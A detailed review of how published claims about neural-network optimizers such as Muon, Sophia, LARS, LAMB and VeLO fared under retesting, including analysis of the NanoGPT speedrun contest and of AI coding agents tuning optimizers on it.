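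Semenov and colleagues also showed that settings few people consider part of an optimizer can reverse a ranking. They compared SOAP and AdamW on a 583-million-parameter model, with batches of 2 million tokens. They first used settings common in public training code (a very small weight decay, a learning rate that stopped falling at a tenth of its peak, and an extra penalty called z-loss) and found SOAP ahead, as its developers had reported. When they raised the weight decay to 0.1, let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak and removed the penalty, AdamW did better. Wen and colleagues, however, found SOAP ahead of a well-tuned AdamW on models of a similar size, so the general comparison remains unsettled.

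### Batch size and training time

An optimizer that works well with large batches can be more useful to a large developer than its speedup at a single batch size suggests. Developers shorten training runs by adding chips, which usually requires larger batches. Up to a point called the critical batch size, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, and the model needs no more data. Beyond that point, the model needs more tokens to reach the same loss, so each further doubling saves less time and uses more computing.

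*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from the company Essential AI, measures how Muon and AdamW compare in this range. The main quantity is

R(B) = T_AdamW(B) / T_Muon(B)

where T(B) is the number of tokens an optimizer needs to reach a chosen loss at batch size B. If R is 1.2, AdamW needs 20% more data than Muon. If R fell towards 1 as B grew, Muon's advantage would vanish on large clusters.

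The researchers trained 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on between 8 and 128 chips, and plotted training time against the number of chips for several target losses. On both web text and Python code, a developer using Muon could finish sooner with the same chips or use fewer chips for the same training time. In models with a billion parameters, R stayed above 1 and did not fall as the batches grew. Both optimizers need more tokens at very large batch sizes, so a constant ratio means Muon saves more tokens there.

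This approach avoids comparing the optimizers at a single batch size, which could favor either one. It is still limited because the researchers tuned most thoroughly at 100 million parameters and used those results to set up the larger runs. Some target losses also came well before the end of training, and Wen and colleagues found that optimizer rankings can still change after such points. For example, models of one, two and four billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach a loss of 3.2, well above the final losses Wen and colleagues recorded at 1.2 billion parameters. Saving 2 billion tokens is a 1.2× speedup if Muon needs 10 billion, but only 1.04× if it needs 50 billion.

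### Why Muon's gain may have shrunk with scale

Wen and colleagues measured a 1.4× speedup for Muon on their smallest model and about 1.1× on their largest. The advantage itself may shrink as models grow, or settings that suit Muon on small models may work less well on large ones, in which case better settings would restore the gain.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, by several of the same researchers and others, supports the second possibility. It starts from the role of weight decay in modern Transformers. Because of the normalization layers, multiplying a weight matrix by a constant often barely changes the output. Training then depends on how fast the matrix changes direction. An update of a given size changes the direction less when the weights are large.

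Weight decay controls this turning speed indirectly. Let r be the size of the matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and let u be the size of the optimizer's update before multiplication by the learning rate η. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, each one adds about η²u² to r², while weight decay λ removes about 2ηλr². The two balance when

r² = ηu² / (2λ)

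In each step, the matrix turns by an angle of roughly ηu/r, which then equals √(2ηλ). Momentum changes the constant, but the angle still depends mainly on the product of learning rate and weight decay. This could explain Xin's finding that good combinations of the two lie along a narrow diagonal. To check this directly on AdamW, the researchers doubled the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.004 and halved the weight decay from 0.2 to 0.1. The training loss hardly changed, while the attention matrices they measured became about twice as large.

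Their method, Hyperball, sets the turning speed directly. It keeps each matrix at its initial size r and makes every update a fixed fraction of that size:

Wₜ₊₁ = r · N(Wₜ − ηₜ r · N(uₜ))

Here uₜ is the update matrix from Muon, Adam or another optimizer, and N divides a matrix by its norm. Each step moves the weight matrix a distance ηₜr and then scales it back to norm r. These weight matrices don't need weight decay.

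Muon with Hyperball, a modified version of Muon, kept a speedup of 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% with ordinary weight decay. Its advantage grew with longer training. The result held with and without an extra normalization step inside the attention layers. When the researchers changed the width or depth of small models, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with two to four for ordinary AdamW and Muon. A learning rate chosen on a small model is therefore less likely to be wrong for a large one when using Hyperball.

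The largest test used an 8-billion-parameter model and 159 billion training tokens. Muon with Hyperball ended with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose both sets of hyperparameters by hand, so unequal tuning could explain part of the gap.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) got a similar result with a different remedy. It uses µP, a set of rules that adjust the learning rate and initial weights to the width of the network, and also reduces weight decay in proportion to width. With these changes, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept speedups of around 1.4× over a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Two separate methods thus recovered much of the missing gain by changing how settings scale, so at least part of the decline Wen and colleagues measured probably came from Muon's settings.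 Neither result shows that the gain persists in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### A gain that a small benchmark missed

The Hyperball researchers also report results from a public optimizer contest that uses a 124-million-parameter model and counts the training steps needed to reach a set loss. Ordinary weight decay and Hyperball compare as follows:

| Base optimizer | Steps with weight decay | Steps with Hyperball |
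|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,625 | 4,875 |
| Muon | 3,325 | 3,325 |
| NorMuon | 3,250 | 3,250 |

In the contest, Hyperball did not reduce the number of steps Muon needed. The final losses were 3.2790 with weight decay and 3.2782 with Hyperball, a difference too small to matter much in practice. A developer who tried Hyperball only with Muon on this benchmark would have had good reason to drop it.

Muon's speedup over AdamW was also smaller in the larger runs. It was about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with 1.7× on the contest's small model, where Muon with weight decay needed about 41% fewer steps than AdamW. The contest's AdamW result came from a single run, so part of the difference may come from a weaker baseline. Adding Hyperball to Muon gave no further gain in the contest, but Hyperball accounted for at least half of the total speedup at the larger size.

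One likely reason is that contestants had already tuned Muon's weight decay for this model and training length. If weight decay mainly sets the turning speed, good tuning can find nearly the right speed for one fixed task, leaving little for Hyperball to improve. Hyperball should help more when the model or the training run grows and the old weight decay no longer fits. The two tests also used different text and different measures of speed, so model size may not be the only reason their results differ.

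## What became of six published claims

Researchers have retested several well-known claims about optimizers and learning-rate schedules, some more than once. The six histories below begin with a 2017 comparison of Adam with SGD and end with Muon's use in some of the largest current language models.

### Adam and performance on new examples

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, compared three adaptive methods (AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam) with SGD, both with and without momentum. They trained each method five times on each of four tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, predicting the next character in *War and Peace*, and parsing sentences in two ways. On CIFAR-10, SGD had a test error of 7.65%, compared with 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. The standard deviations were below 0.2 points, so seed noise can't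 explain the gap. Other gaps were much smaller, such as 91.24 for SGD against 91.11 for Adam on one parsing task. Wilson and colleagues concluded that adaptive methods do worse on new examples even when they fit the training data equally well or better.

They also constructed a problem on which adaptive methods fail badly. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, and slightly more than half of the labels are positive. The first feature equals the label, the next two always equal 1, and every example also has a few features that appear in no other example. On this problem, the adaptive methods reach a solution in which all nonzero weights have the same size, τ. Only the first three features of a new example have nonzero weights, so its score is

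τ(y + 1 + 1) = τ(y + 2)

The score is 3τ for a positive example and τ for a negative one. Both are above zero, so the classifier labels every new example positive and is wrong almost half the time. SGD finds the solution with the smallest weights overall. With many training examples, this solution puts a weight near 1 on the first feature and weights near zero on the two constant features, so it classifies new examples correctly.

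Wilson and colleagues left the constant ε in Adam's update out of their theory, and in their experiments they tuned only the learning rate and its decay. When Choi and colleagues tuned ε and the other settings too, Adam and SGD had nearly identical errors on the same CIFAR-10 network. A large enough ε would also lead Adam close to SGD's solution in the constructed problem. The CIFAR-10 test also had no separate validation data, and Wilson and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest training loss, which may not be the best for new images.

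Small differences remain on some image networks. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Nesterov momentum and Adam, then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Validation accuracy was 76.7% with Nesterov momentum and 76.4% with Adam. In language-model pretraining, Wen and colleagues found that training and validation loss followed roughly the same trend for every optimizer, so an optimizer that fitted the training text better also did better on new text. The general claim against adaptive methods has therefore failed, although SGD can still beat Adam when Adam's ε is left at its default. Wilson and colleagues also reported that Adam needed as much tuning as SGD, when many people thought it needed none. This less famous finding has held up better.

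### LARS and LAMB at very large batch sizes

Yang You and colleagues designed LARS (2017) and LAMB (2019) for training with very large batches. Both methods rescale each layer's update separately, with LARS modifying momentum SGD and LAMB modifying Adam. LARS became the standard optimizer for ResNet-50 in MLPerf, a contest to train fixed networks the fastest. Winning entries used it with batches of 32,768 and 65,536 images. Yang You and colleagues also claimed that Adam could not match LAMB on BERT at batch sizes above 16,384.

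According to Nado and colleagues, the original LARS paper did not test any other optimizer on ResNet-50 at the same batch size. MLPerf did not provide this comparison either, because it compares computer systems and allowed only LARS or momentum SGD on this task. Competitors had little reason to spend time on an optimizer that nobody had yet made competitive.

Nado and colleagues tuned Nesterov momentum for the ResNet-50 task at a batch size of 32,768, with a limit of 2,512 steps and a target accuracy of 75.9%. Over 50 runs each, both optimizers had a median accuracy of 75.97%. LARS reached the target in 35 runs and Nesterov momentum in 34. To get this result, they had to copy several details from the public LARS code, such as leaving some parameters out of the penalty on large weights. They also found that the two optimizers needed differently shaped warmups:

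| Rise of the learning rate during warmup | Nesterov momentum | LARS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.79% | 75.97% |
| Quadratic | 75.92% | 75.69% |

A researcher would have found LARS ahead by 0.18 points with the linear warmup for both optimizers, but behind by 0.23 points with the quadratic warmup.

Nado and colleagues tuned Adam on BERT and compared it with the published LAMB results. At a batch size of 32,768, Adam scored 91.58 on a question-answering test and LAMB scored 91.48 after the same number of steps. When training began with batches of 65,536, Adam scored 91.04 and LAMB 90.58. Two errors in the public BERT code had weakened the earlier Adam baseline. The code left out Adam's correction for averages that start at zero, and its learning rate jumped when the decay began. The researchers found the faulty schedule in more than 3,000 copies of the code on GitHub.

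These results are strong evidence that large batches don't require LAMB, but weaker evidence that Adam is better, because nobody retuned LAMB for the comparison. Nado and colleagues do not claim that Nesterov momentum beats LARS. Nesterov momentum fitted the training images better (78.97% against 78.07%) but did no better on new images, so they suggest that the layer-by-layer rescaling in LARS may work mainly by limiting overfitting.

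They also repeated the ImageNet test with 6,000 steps and a simple cosine schedule. LARS reached 76.9%, close to Nesterov momentum's 76.7%. LAMB reached 76.3% when Adam updated the biases and normalization parameters, but only 27.3% when LAMB updated all the parameters. The original claim that these batch sizes need a special optimizer is therefore wrong. An optimizer could still have an advantage at large batch sizes, as Muon did over AdamW in Essential AI's tests.

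### The schedule in the 2020 scaling laws

A developer with a fixed computing budget C can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated that the best model size N grows as

N ∝ Cᵃ

with a = 0.88. With ten times the compute, a developer should then make the model 7.6 times as large and use only 1.3 times as much data. Their estimate influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) instead found an exponent near 0.5, which means that both model and data should grow about 3.2-fold. They trained a model called Chinchilla on this basis, and it outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount of compute.

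Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier error on the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long cosine schedule for all runs instead of fitting it to each run's length. The 2022 paper showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that the mismatch changes the best balance of model size and data.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the older result and then corrected one suspected cause after another. These are their estimates on one of two collections of web text:

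| Setup | Exponent a | Best number of tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also fitting a cosine decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimizer settings, with no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first correction matters because the output layer takes a large share of the compute in small models. Leaving it out made the compute estimate about 10% too low for large models and 90% too low for the smallest. The warmup was also too long. At about 1.6 billion tokens, it was at least as long as the best complete training run for some small models. These models needed extra data to get past the warmup, so the best model size came out too low at small budgets and then seemed to grow too quickly as budgets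 increased.

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length changed the exponent by only 0.03. The original schedule covered 131 billion tokens, but the best runs in this range used less than 10 billion, so the learning rate had barely fallen when they ended. In the last step, the researchers removed the decay and chose the learning rate, batch size and β₂ for each model size. The exponent then matched the one found by Hoffmann and colleagues, so that result does not depend on matching the decay to the run.

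Decay still lowered the loss substantially, but it had little effect on the exponent because that depends on which model size does best at each budget. A change that helps every size about equally doesn't change which size is best, whereas an overlong warmup hurts small models most. The same kind of mistake could affect optimizer comparisons. If a researcher uses settings that suit AdamW on large models but not small ones, a new optimizer's advantage will seem to shrink with scale.

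The experiments by Porian and colleagues were about as large as those of Kaplan and colleagues but much smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. They tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, which could favor an answer near that ratio. Their own check suggested the effect was small. They note that a separate study by Pearce and Song also found that the output layer mattered and that learning-rate decay was unnecessary.

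The Chinchilla scaling law has held up better than the same paper's explanation of the earlier error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately altered the parameter counts used to derive the law and found that the main results held even under sizable changes.

### VeLO, an optimizer trained on other tasks

VeLO is an optimizer that is itself a neural network. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained it by having it train many small models and adjusting it to lower their final training loss. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). For each block of a model's weights, one part of VeLO reads statistics such as average gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It then generates a tiny network that calculates the update for each weight.

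Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which took less than an hour on one chip. They measured how many steps Adam, with a tuned learning rate, needed to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. VeLO was more than 4 times as fast on about half the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14% of them. On over 85% of the tasks, it beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW. The test covered far more tasks than most optimizer papers do, but the tasks were similar to those used to train VeLO, so the results can't show how well it would do on different ones.

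The same paper reported that, outside this range, VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models above about 500 million parameters and in runs approaching 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned older optimizer that used a quarter of the batch size.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four of the AlgoPerf workloads against five standard optimizers at default settings. They set separate targets for performance on training data and validation data, and a time limit for each workload:

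| Optimizer | Training targets reached | Validation targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| NAdamW | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| VeLO | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO does not train faster. Their results support this for training loss, which VeLO was designed to lower, but VeLO had the best score for time to reach the validation targets. The researchers suggest that it benefited from overfitting less. The validation comparison was a weak test because the baselines were untuned. On ImageNet, VeLO reached 72.9% accuracy and NAdamW 71.4%, but a baseline with settings from a hyperparameter search reached 77.5%.

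The results of the original study and the retest conflict even on the workloads they share. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam's training loss on ResNet-50 but not on the molecule task. In the retest, VeLO had a lower training loss than Adam on the molecule task (0.0153 against 0.0165) but a much higher one on ResNet-50 (0.105 against 0.047). The Adam baselines may explain part of the conflict, because the original study's baseline used weight decay, which tends to raise training loss, and the retest's did not.

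Rezk and colleagues also rejected the claim that VeLO has no hyperparameters. Users must specify in advance how many steps the run will last, and VeLO trains more aggressively if they give a lower number. With the full number of steps, it reached the training target for molecules but missed the one for ad clicks. With 75% of that number, it reached the ad-click target but missed the one for molecules.

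Newer learned optimizers have addressed some of these problems. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an update rule in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with tiny images. They let the user set the learning rate instead of having the network learn it. The rule remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, where it outperformed VeLO and AdamW.

The AdamW baseline may have been weak. The search covered seven learning rates up to 0.001, but Wen and colleagues found that 0.002 was best for a model of similar size. Celo2 also applies Muon's Newton–Schulz step to the learned update, so part of its gain may come from Muon. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that an improved version of Celo2 beat well-tuned AdamW on every task tested, but that Muon still reached the lowest loss on language models. Learned optimizers have become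 more practical since VeLO, but they have not replaced the best hand-designed ones.

### Sophia's 2× and the order of the data

Sophia's developers took more care over their baseline than most. Liu and colleagues proposed a strict rule for claiming a 2× speedup. If L is the final loss, T the number of steps and H a choice of hyperparameters, the claim requires

min over H₁ of L(AdamW, T, H₁) ≥ L(Sophia, T/2, H₂)

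AdamW is run for its full number of steps with the best settings for that length. To count as twice as fast, Sophia must reach a loss at least as low in half as many steps, with some choice of settings H₂. The rule allows no tolerance because halving a run often raises the loss only slightly, so if a slightly higher loss were acceptable, AdamW would count as twice as fast as itself.

The researchers also followed most of the rule in practice. They tuned AdamW's peak learning rate on a grid for models of 125 and 355 million parameters. For larger models, they raised it until a further increase of 25% made training fail. They had chosen the other settings on a 30-million-parameter model. The table compares final losses for the better of two versions of Sophia with those for AdamW:

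| Parameters | Training text | AdamW | Sophia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | OpenWebText | 2.921 | 2.875 | 0.046 |
| 355 million | OpenWebText | 2.691 | 2.627 | 0.064 |
| 770 million | OpenWebText | 2.613 | 2.524 | 0.089 |
| 1.5 billion | The Pile | 2.250 | 2.218 | 0.032 |
| 6.6 billion | The Pile | 1.992 | 1.969 | 0.023 |

These gaps are many times larger than the seed noise that other researchers have measured in pretraining. They grew with model size on OpenWebText, as Liu and colleagues emphasized, but not on the Pile. (Smaller gaps in loss don't necessarily mean smaller speedups.)

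Wen and colleagues traced AdamW's low learning rate in the original Sophia experiments to training text that the software had not fully shuffled. In their own setup, Sophia gave no significant speedup over AdamW on models below 500 million parameters. Kaddour and colleagues had already found no gain from Sophia on BERT and T5.

More tuning runs for AdamW would not have exposed this problem, because the low learning rate was best for data in that order. Sophia limits the size of each weight's update, which may have helped it train on the poorly shuffled text. If so, the 2× was a real advantage on an unusual workload and came mostly from the workload interaction W, not the tuning difference T. The retests do not settle whether Sophia has an advantage on models with billions of parameters.

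### Muon in production models

Muon came out of a public speed contest on one small language model, so its first evidence was as narrow as that for any optimizer in this section. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot then tested a modified Muon at a larger scale by training a model called Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, about 3 billion of 16 billion.

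Moonshot reported a 2× speedup from Muon. When Wen and colleagues compared Muon with a well-tuned AdamW, Muon was still faster, but the speedup was only 1.1× to 1.4×.

According to METR and Xin, developers have since used Muon for much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and MAI-Base-2. Wen and colleagues write that developers still use AdamW in production, with the notable exception of Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained with a Muon variant called MuonClip.

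These models are good evidence that Muon can be stable in very large runs, which experiments on models with a billion parameters could not establish. They also suggest that its extra computation is acceptable, at least on the systems of the companies that trained them. Before most of these models appeared, *Dion* (2025) had questioned this for a model the size of Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters. An earlier estimate of 0.5% overhead assumed that no two chips repeated the same calculation, but *Dion* pointed out that existing software repeated a lot of work across chips. The paper proposed a rival optimizer, but its point about the software was specific enough to check.

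Adoption is much weaker evidence of how large the gain is. A developer training a flagship model rarely repeats the full run with AdamW, and the new model usually differs from its predecessor in data and architecture too. If Kimi K2 does better than an older model, that doesn't show how much Muon contributed. The developer may have made smaller comparisons before choosing an optimizer, but outsiders can judge these only if they are published. A list of adopters also leaves out developers that tried Muon and went back to AdamW.

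The earlier cases show that popular methods can rest on weak evidence. LARS was the standard choice in MLPerf, and Microsoft and Nvidia included LAMB in their training software, before Nado and colleagues showed that ordinary optimizers worked as well. Developers also used the 2020 scaling law to choose the sizes of several large models. Each method worked well enough for people to keep using it, and few users had reason to test the alternative.

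Muon has stronger support because it has been tested in some large matched comparisons. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares it with AdamW on two mixture-of-experts designs. One is Nvidia's Nemotron Nano V3, which has 30 billion parameters (3 billion active per token) and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion parameters (8 billion active) and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. On downstream tests, Muon matched or beat AdamW at the ordinary batch size. It kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. The gains were largest in coding and commonsense reasoning.

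Despite the downward trend in Wen and colleagues' data, this result makes it unlikely that Muon's advantage disappears above a billion parameters. But "matched or beat" could still mean only a small gain at the ordinary batch size. Much of Muon's value to large developers may come from the larger batches.

The same paper also reports better results when AdamW, not Muon, updates the small convolutions in the model's Mamba layers, which are an alternative to attention. *MuonAll* reports that Moonshot found Muon only equalled AdamW when fine-tuning a public pretrained model. A developer who fine-tunes existing models therefore has less reason to switch to Muon than one who pretrains new ones.

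### Causes that recur

The most common cause of exaggerated claims was a baseline that was not run at its best settings. Wilson and colleagues left Adam's ε at its default, LAMB's developers compared LAMB with a poorly tuned Adam, and Moonshot gave AdamW a low learning rate when testing Muon. The 2020 scaling law also depended on settings that were worse for small models than for large ones.

Several errors were outside the optimizer's update rule and would not have appeared in a table of hyperparameters. They include the faulty schedule in the BERT code, the unshuffled text in Sophia's experiments and the output layer missing from the 2020 compute estimates. Researchers found them by reading code or by changing one part of the setup at a time. Repeating the original runs with new seeds would have reproduced the errors.

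VeLO and LARS both did better against their rivals on new examples than on training data, so a researcher could have made either one look better or worse by choosing which result to report. VeLO's largest speedups came on tasks similar to those it was trained on.

These six cases can't show how often claims about optimizers fail. They are well known partly because later researchers found something surprising, and many other claims have never had a published retest. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to choose a sample of claims before knowing how they turned out and retest all of them.

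## Public speed contests on a single task

Several weak baselines in these histories lasted for years because nobody had a strong reason to retune them. Keller Jordan, Muon's main developer, wants to use public contests to give people that reason. If anyone can set a record by finding better settings for the old method, competitors should keep tuning it until it is hard to beat. This is the best argument for trusting a result from one benchmark.

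### Jordan's argument for contests

Jordan notes in the 2024 write-up of Muon that researchers have published many optimizers that seemed to beat AdamW, often by a wide margin, but companies that spend billions of dollars on training have rarely adopted them. A faster optimizer would save these companies a lot of money, so Jordan concludes that the research is at fault, usually because the AdamW baselines were poorly tuned. (Switching optimizers is also risky, so the lack of adoption is only weak evidence that a method fails.) Jordan wants the field to require new methods to succeed in a competitive task whenever possible.

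A contest can correct a weak baseline in two ways. A new entry has to beat the previous record, which rivals have probably tuned well if the contest is popular. If they haven't, someone can later take the record by tuning the standard method properly. Jordan adds that standard methods usually have faster software and need less computation per step, so switching back from a useless new method should by itself speed up training.

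Jordan's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. On October 15, 2024, replacing AdamW with Muon improved the record by 35%. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon. Each Muon step takes longer than an AdamW step, so anyone who found settings that let AdamW finish in as few steps could have taken the record by switching back to it. So instead of trusting Jordan's own tuning, readers only have to believe that some contestants know how to tune AdamW and want the record. By 2025, Jordan had gone further, saying "I only trust speedruns" (quoted in *Muon in Modded NanoGPT*, Srivastava, 2025).

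The argument is strong on the tuning difference T, where ordinary papers are weakest. METR (2026) estimated in July that contributors had spent about 1,650 hours on the speedrun by April, far more than a typical research team can put into a baseline. The estimate is rough because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses from the code.

Rivals still have to test the right alternative, and MLPerf's competitors did not do so with LARS. Speedrun contestants also missed a bug. According to METR, the compiled program had ignored one of the settings for months before an AI system called Station found the problem.

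### What a speedrun record measures

The speedrun began in May 2024. Contestants race to train a model, originally based on the smallest version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, until its loss reaches 3.28 on held-out text from the web collection FineWeb. They use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and may change the architecture, the optimizer and the software. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of 31×.

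METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7× speedup, adapted techniques 3.0× and new inventions 1.6×, which multiply to about 31×. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. Switching to a new attention library alone made training 30% faster. Most of the total speedup therefore came from sources other than a better optimizer.

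Every record also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Srivastava, who set several of the records, warns that the model is small and has an unusual architecture. Srivastava also found that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the speedrun, although a selective version later helped. In Moonshot's much longer runs, Muon without weight decay was faster at first, but some weights grew too large, and Muon with weight decay ended up ahead. A company that used a speedrun recipe without weight decay for a long run would therefore have got a worse model.

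### The optimizer track and its rule against lucky seeds

In 2026, Jordan added Track 3, which isolates the optimizer by fixing the model, the data and the batch size of 524,288 tokens. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and related hyperparameters. The score is the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, however long each step takes.

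Counting steps removes differences in software and hardware from the comparison, but it also removes part of the self-correction that Jordan described. In a race against the clock, a useless component slows every step, so a rival gains by deleting it. On Track 3, deleting a useless component saves no steps, so contestants have little reason to look for one.

Hu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization*, give the rule that guards against lucky seeds. If n runs have a mean loss of L̄ at the claimed step, the entry counts only if

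(3.28 − L̄) × √n ≥ 0.004

A single run must reach a loss of 3.276, the mean of four runs 3.278, and the mean of 16 runs 3.279. The standard deviation across seeds is about 0.0013, so the required margin below 3.28 is always about 3.1 standard errors. If an optimizer's true average loss at the claimed step were exactly 3.28, it would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

The rule compares each entry with the target, not with the previous record, so it doesn't test whether one record is better than another. It also lets contestants claim fewer steps by running more seeds. An entry with one run must beat the target loss by 0.004, but an entry with 31 runs must beat it by only 0.0007. The results from Hu and colleagues imply that lowering the loss by 0.001 near the end of training takes at least 15 steps. Someone who ran an unchanged optimizer 31 times instead of once could therefore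 claim about 50 fewer steps.

### How far tuning moved the Muon baseline

The track's first published results, dated April 26, 2026, came from Jordan. The *Leaderboard* of a group of AI agents lists them as 5,625 steps for AdamW, and 3,600 and 3,500 for Muon at two settings. Other contestants then improved Muon's settings without changing its update rule. The last column of the table divides AdamW's 5,625 steps by Muon's step count.

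| Muon baseline | Steps | Apparent speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.02, weight decay 0.01 | 3,600 | 1.56× |
| Learning rate 0.025, weight decay 0.0125 | 3,500 | 1.61× |
| Tuned by contestants | 3,325 | 1.69× |
| Tuned further | 3,250 | 1.73× |

Some of the 350-step reduction came from finishing closer to the maximum loss the rule allowed. The first two Muon runs ended at a loss of 3.274, well below that limit, while the 3,250-step baseline averaged 3.2787 over ten runs. At 15 steps per 0.001 of loss, this difference accounts for at least 70 steps. Better settings account for most of the rest.

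Later methods show much smaller gains when they are compared with a tuned baseline. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) introduces HyMUON, which reached the target in 3,200 steps on average over eight seeds. This would have been a 12.5% speedup over Jordan's first Muon run, but it is a 1.6% speedup over the public 3,250-step baseline. The runs used a HyMUON configuration made for this track, so both sides of the comparison were tuned for the task. Jordan's argument implies that the gain should be small in such a comparison, and few ordinary papers report one this small as their result.

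AdamW did not get the same tuning. In June 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* still used AdamW's 5,625-step result from April in its comparison, so Muon's apparent lead had grown from 1.56× to about 1.7× with no change to either update rule. Jordan's AdamW run had a learning rate of 0.0015, less than a fifth of the 0.008 that Wen and colleagues found best for a model of similar size. The architectures differ, so 0.008 may not suit the contest's model, but it is worth testing. Contests give people much more reason to tune the leading method than the older one that most readers use. A contestant who lowered AdamW's count to 5,000 steps would improve the evidence about Muon but would not come near the record.

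Results close to the threshold can also seem to conflict. Hu and colleagues report that their tuned Muon baseline, run with eight seeds, did not pass within 3,250 steps. The public baseline, run with ten, passed at 3,250. Under the rule, an average of 3.2787 scores 0.0042 with ten runs but 0.0038 with eight, so the same optimizer could pass with ten runs and fail with eight.

### What the list of records leaves out

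In April 2026, METR published a note on using the speedrun to measure progress in AI research. Three of its warnings apply equally to optimizers.

The first is survivorship bias, because the list of records contains only ideas that worked. The two contributors METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one estimated spending about 20 hours on dead ends around a single record. Outsiders can't tell how many versions of a new optimizer a contestant tried before one passed, and the significance rule is the same for a version chosen from hundreds as for a first attempt.

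Scale is another problem, because the ideas that help train a model with 124 million parameters on eight GPUs may differ from those that help train one with more than 100 billion. The note cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the largest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. A contest on one small model can't distinguish such innovations from tricks that help only small models. It can also miss an improvement that matters mainly at larger sizes, as happened with Hyperball.

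METR's remaining warning, contamination, applies when the contestants are AI models. The records, code and related papers are public, so a model may have learned a solution during training. It can then appear to discover an optimizer improvement that it has effectively copied. METR later found such contamination in agent runs that started from an early speedrun record. The improvement is still real on the benchmark, but the agent's result may not independently confirm the idea.

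### Ten thousand runs by AI agents

The company Prime Intellect released far more of its failures than most contestants do. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports on two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), that worked on Track 3 for about two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 GPU hours, and the company's staff intervened about 100 times. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

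The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods. Much of the 2,930-step recipe came from public entries by human contestants. It used a Muon variant called Contra-Muon, applied SOAP to some weight matrices, and added several adjustments to weight sizes and schedules. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline.

The agents were worse at finding out which components mattered. They kept adding components and rarely tried removing any, so Prime Intellect ran separate tests that left out one component at a time. For the record recipe, a thorough round of these tests, with some retuning, saved about 20 steps by removing components that were making the result worse. Before that round, a reader could easily have taken a component's presence in a leading recipe as evidence that it helped.

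The agents also rejected methods too quickly. When they tested a new optimizer, they did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect says that Shampoo and SOAP, for example, may have deserved more effort in the first session, and SOAP later became part of the 2,930-step recipe. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had fallen, although rankings can change as it falls.

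These mistakes bias the comparison against the new method, which is the reverse of the usual bias. In the agents' search, the existing recipe benefited from thousands of runs, and a new method had to beat it at settings chosen for something else. A record on Track 3 is therefore stronger evidence that a method works than a failed attempt is evidence that it doesn't.

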